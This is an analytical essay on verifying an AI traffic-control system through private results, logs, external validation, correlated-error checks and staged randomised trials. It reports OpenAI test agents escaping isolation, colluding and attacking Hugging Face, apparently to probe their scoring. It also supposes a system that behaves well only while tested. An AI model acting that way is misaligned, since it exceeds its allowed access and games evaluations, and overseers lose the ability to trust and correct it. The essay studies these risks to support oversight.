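Most research doesn't end in a proof that a computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead checked an AI agent's work against the knowledge of researchers who had already studied the same question but hadn't published their answer. They took two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to computing power and the web. The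 researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical faults themselves. But one agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". A traffic system could also run every simulation correctly and still draw a conclusion the results don't support.

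Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs or code that the agents were hiding anything. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments failed. The AI reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance, and it listed many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

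The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, which could have biased their grades. Blind reviewers would avoid this problem but are less reliable. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The test also covered only two questions, and newer models may do better.

The council could use the same method by keeping some results private. If the city tested longer green lights at a few junctions last year and never published the results, the council could ask the system to forecast them before showing it the data. This would test the world model on a real change to the signals, and the system couldn't look up the answer. It would test honesty less well, since a system that recognises an old event may guess that the council already knows what happened.

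### Who made the discovery

Outside evidence can also change what we can conclude about an AI from a correct result. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times* (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

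Anthropic benefits if its model seems capable of discoveries, and scientists' careers depend on getting credit for theirs. The two accounts can both be true, because "helped discover" doesn't specify how much of the idea came from the model. Laboratory experiments can answer the separate question of whether the enzyme system exists.

Dated notebooks and conversation logs are the best evidence for a dispute like this. If a correct, unpublished detail appears in the model's answers before anyone has typed it in, the model probably worked it out. If the scientists typed it in first, the model's answer is not evidence that it discovered the detail, nor does it independently confirm their finding. The council could mistake repetition for confirmation in the same way if its engineers tell the system they suspect short crossing times are causing crashes, and it later reports the same thing. A record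 of what the engineers and the system each knew, and when, would prevent this.

### Logs of what agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

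OpenAI had a stake in how people explained the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the program that scored them worked. Another natural explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Logs can help separate these explanations because each predicts a different record. Agents that wanted the answers would probably search for them, share them and stop looking once they had them, while agents that wanted to understand the scoring would discuss how it awarded points and might continue even after finding some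 answers.

Messages the agents wrote during the events have an advantage over explanations given afterwards, because the agents used them to work together and a false message could have disrupted their own plans. But the messages are still the agents' own accounts, and an AI's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour. The times and order of the agents' actions are stronger evidence, if the agents couldn't alter the program that recorded them.

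If the city lets the system control its traffic signals, it should log every light change on a computer that the system can't write to. Suppose crashes rise at one junction and the system reports that a broken sensor is the cause. The log would show whether the sensor failed before the crashes began, and whether the system had changed the timings that week.

### A sepsis alarm tested at another hospital

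Epic, which makes medical-records software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's figures, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at telling patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't (guessing scores 0.5). Epic had a stake in the result, and most hospitals that used the model had no independent test to compare with those figures.

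In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's score fell to 0.63. At the threshold the researchers examined, it raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

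The researchers also compared the alarms with what doctors were already doing. Only 183 of the 843 patients with a correct alarm hadn't received antibiotics in time. So the model could have helped about 7% of the patients with sepsis, while raising nearly 7,000 alarms. The council should likewise compare the system with the city's engineers, who may already know which junctions are dangerous.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect sepsis already, so a model that uses those orders may be flagging cases that doctors already suspect.

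The 2021 figures therefore don't show how well the revised model works. A good result at one hospital also wouldn't guarantee a good result at another, especially if each trains its own version. The council should ask for results from cities that had no part in building the traffic system and check again after major updates.

### Second opinions that share the same errors

A council without outside evidence might ask a second AI. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7% and Preseen's 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question.

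The agreement makes it less likely that either system made a random slip, such as misreading the question. But nobody will know the outcome until 2040, and all three forecasters could be wrong for the same reason. FutureSearch's system had cited fifty years of failed efforts to make a cold vaccine, which anyone researching the question would find. It also described the goal as extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI speeds up medicine more than most people expect, three forecasts based on slower progress could all be too low.

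The two systems also gave similar forecasts for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced through checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. The author supports such a treaty and didn't give up on it, because he doubted that either system was good at questions so unlike the ones in its tests. He admitted that this looked bad, but the agreement between the two systems isn't evidence that either is competent on that kind of question.

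AI forecasters often have a lot in common, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. For *Programming Prescience* (2026), Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. The tournament gave entrants a template with a news search service and an instruction to act as a professional forecaster, though builders could change these parts and choose their own language model. The bots also posted their forecasts and reasons publicly, where other entrants could read them. Dhawka and colleagues didn't measure how often the bots made the same mistakes.

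Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared mistakes across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors when different companies had built them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways as Anthropic's model.

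Suppose the council starts at 50% and two advisers say yes. Both are like the honest adviser in the earlier example, whose yes has a likelihood ratio of 9. The table shows how confident the council should be if the second adviser sometimes repeats the first one's answer and otherwise judges independently.

| How often the second adviser repeats the first | Likelihood ratio of two yeses | Council's confidence |
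|---|---|---|
| Never | 81 | 99% |
| Half the time | 15.5 | 94% |
| 90% of the time | 9.8 | 91% |
| Always | 9 | 90% |

For numerical forecasts, let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If the errors are equally large on average, the mean of n forecasts is as precise as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, two forecasts are worth 1.33 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of forecasts is worth more than 2.

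The council can estimate this correlation if both systems have made forecasts about the same past events. It can also ask each system for its sources and check how much they overlap. A second opinion is worth more if it uses different evidence. One builder told Dhawka and colleagues that his bot had opened the web page a question was about, taken an image of it and counted 29 dots to estimate a number of cities. A bot that relied only on news articles could easily have missed that evidence. For the handover, an engineer who has spent a week watching the junctions may add more than another AI that has read the same reports.

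### A trial at the junctions

The council can also create outside evidence by running a trial. Choosing the junctions by lottery would remove confounding, and the council could limit the harm from a dangerous system by starting with only 20 junctions, ten quiet and ten busy. At the crash rates used earlier, these would have about 30 injury crashes in three months under the old signals. The council could decide in advance to switch the old signals back on if there are 42 in that time under the new system.

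| True effect of AI control | Expected injury crashes in three months | Chance of reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 2% |
| 10% more crashes | 33 | 7% |
| 50% more crashes | 45 | 69% |
| Twice as many crashes | 60 | 99% |

If the system doubled the crash rate, the junctions would typically reach the limit after about nine weeks, with 21 more crashes than the old signals would have had by then. But the limit works only if crash reports arrive within days. The first stage would also probably miss a 10% increase, so passing it means only that the system isn't extremely dangerous.

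In the second stage, the AI controls 100 junctions, half of them quiet and half busy, while the other 100 keep the old signals for comparison. Before the lottery, the system must predict the number of injury crashes in each group. If it claims a 10% reduction, it should predict about 1,080 crashes at its junctions over two years and 1,200 at the others. The council gives the city's auditor a copy of the prediction, the date of the final count, and the definition of an injury crash.

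Writing this down prevents the system from choosing a favourable measure afterwards. If it could choose among 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. If the council sticks to injury crashes and the result matches the prediction exactly, that result is about 20 times as likely under a 10% reduction as under no change. If the council had considered the two equally likely beforehand, it should now be about 95% confident in the reduction.

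The crash counts should come from police and hospital records, not from the AI's sensors. Police may never hear about a minor bicycle accident, and a hospital may not record where an injury happened. If the records miss the same share of crashes at both groups of junctions, the comparison is still fair. But if the new signals come with cameras that raise the share of crashes the police record from 70% to 80%, a real 10% reduction would look like a 3% increase (0.9 × 80/70 ≈ 1.03). Hospital records don't depend on the cameras, so they could reveal the problem. The staff who decide which injuries count shouldn't know which junctions the AI controls.

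The city also needs a way to return to the old signals. Engineers should leave the old controllers in place and practise switching to them before the trial begins, using equipment that works without the AI. The council could make the system's authority expire after two years unless members vote to renew it. The city would then return to the old signals by default if the council were divided or had stopped paying attention. Keeping the old controllers makes the trial more expensive, because the city has to maintain two sets.

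### Where a trial fails

Even a good trial can miss rare disasters. Suppose the AI never shows green in every direction at any of the 100 junctions during the two years. If each junction had a 1.5% chance of such a failure every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 200 junction-years. At that 1.5% rate, a city with 200 junctions would have about three such failures a year. A separate circuit that physically prevents conflicting green lights would protect people better than a longer trial. Other failures, such as a software fault that stops all the signals at once, may appear only when the AI controls the whole city.

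A trial also can't show in advance whether an irreversible decision is safe. If the city scraps the old controllers and dismisses the engineers who understood them, it can't easily return to the old system if the results are bad. The council can postpone these steps until it has tested the AI's control of the signals, but some decisions can't be split into a test and a later commitment. For example, a city that wants to sell its whole signal network can't first sell a randomly chosen half and take it back two years later.

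Long-term effects take too long to observe. Drivers may be careful at unfamiliar signals for a few months and then start speeding, and traffic may keep changing for years as families move house. The council could wait five years to measure these effects, but by then the supplier may have replaced the software several times. The result would describe a system no longer in use, as the 2021 sepsis study now does.

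The trial is least useful against a system that behaves well only while the council is testing it. In laboratory experiments, models often recognise when they are being tested, and a trial the council voted on in public wouldn't be hard to recognise. The lottery doesn't help, because the same system controls every junction in its group and could behave well at all of them until the full handover.

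The council can reduce this problem by continuing the comparison after the handover. It could keep 20 junctions on the old signals, again ten quiet and ten busy, and choose new ones by lottery every year. If crashes at the other 180 rose by 50%, the difference would reach twice its standard error in about three months. A 10% rise would take about four years to detect that clearly. The comparison would still come too late to prevent a single disastrous act, and it would protect the city only while the council could take back control of the signals.
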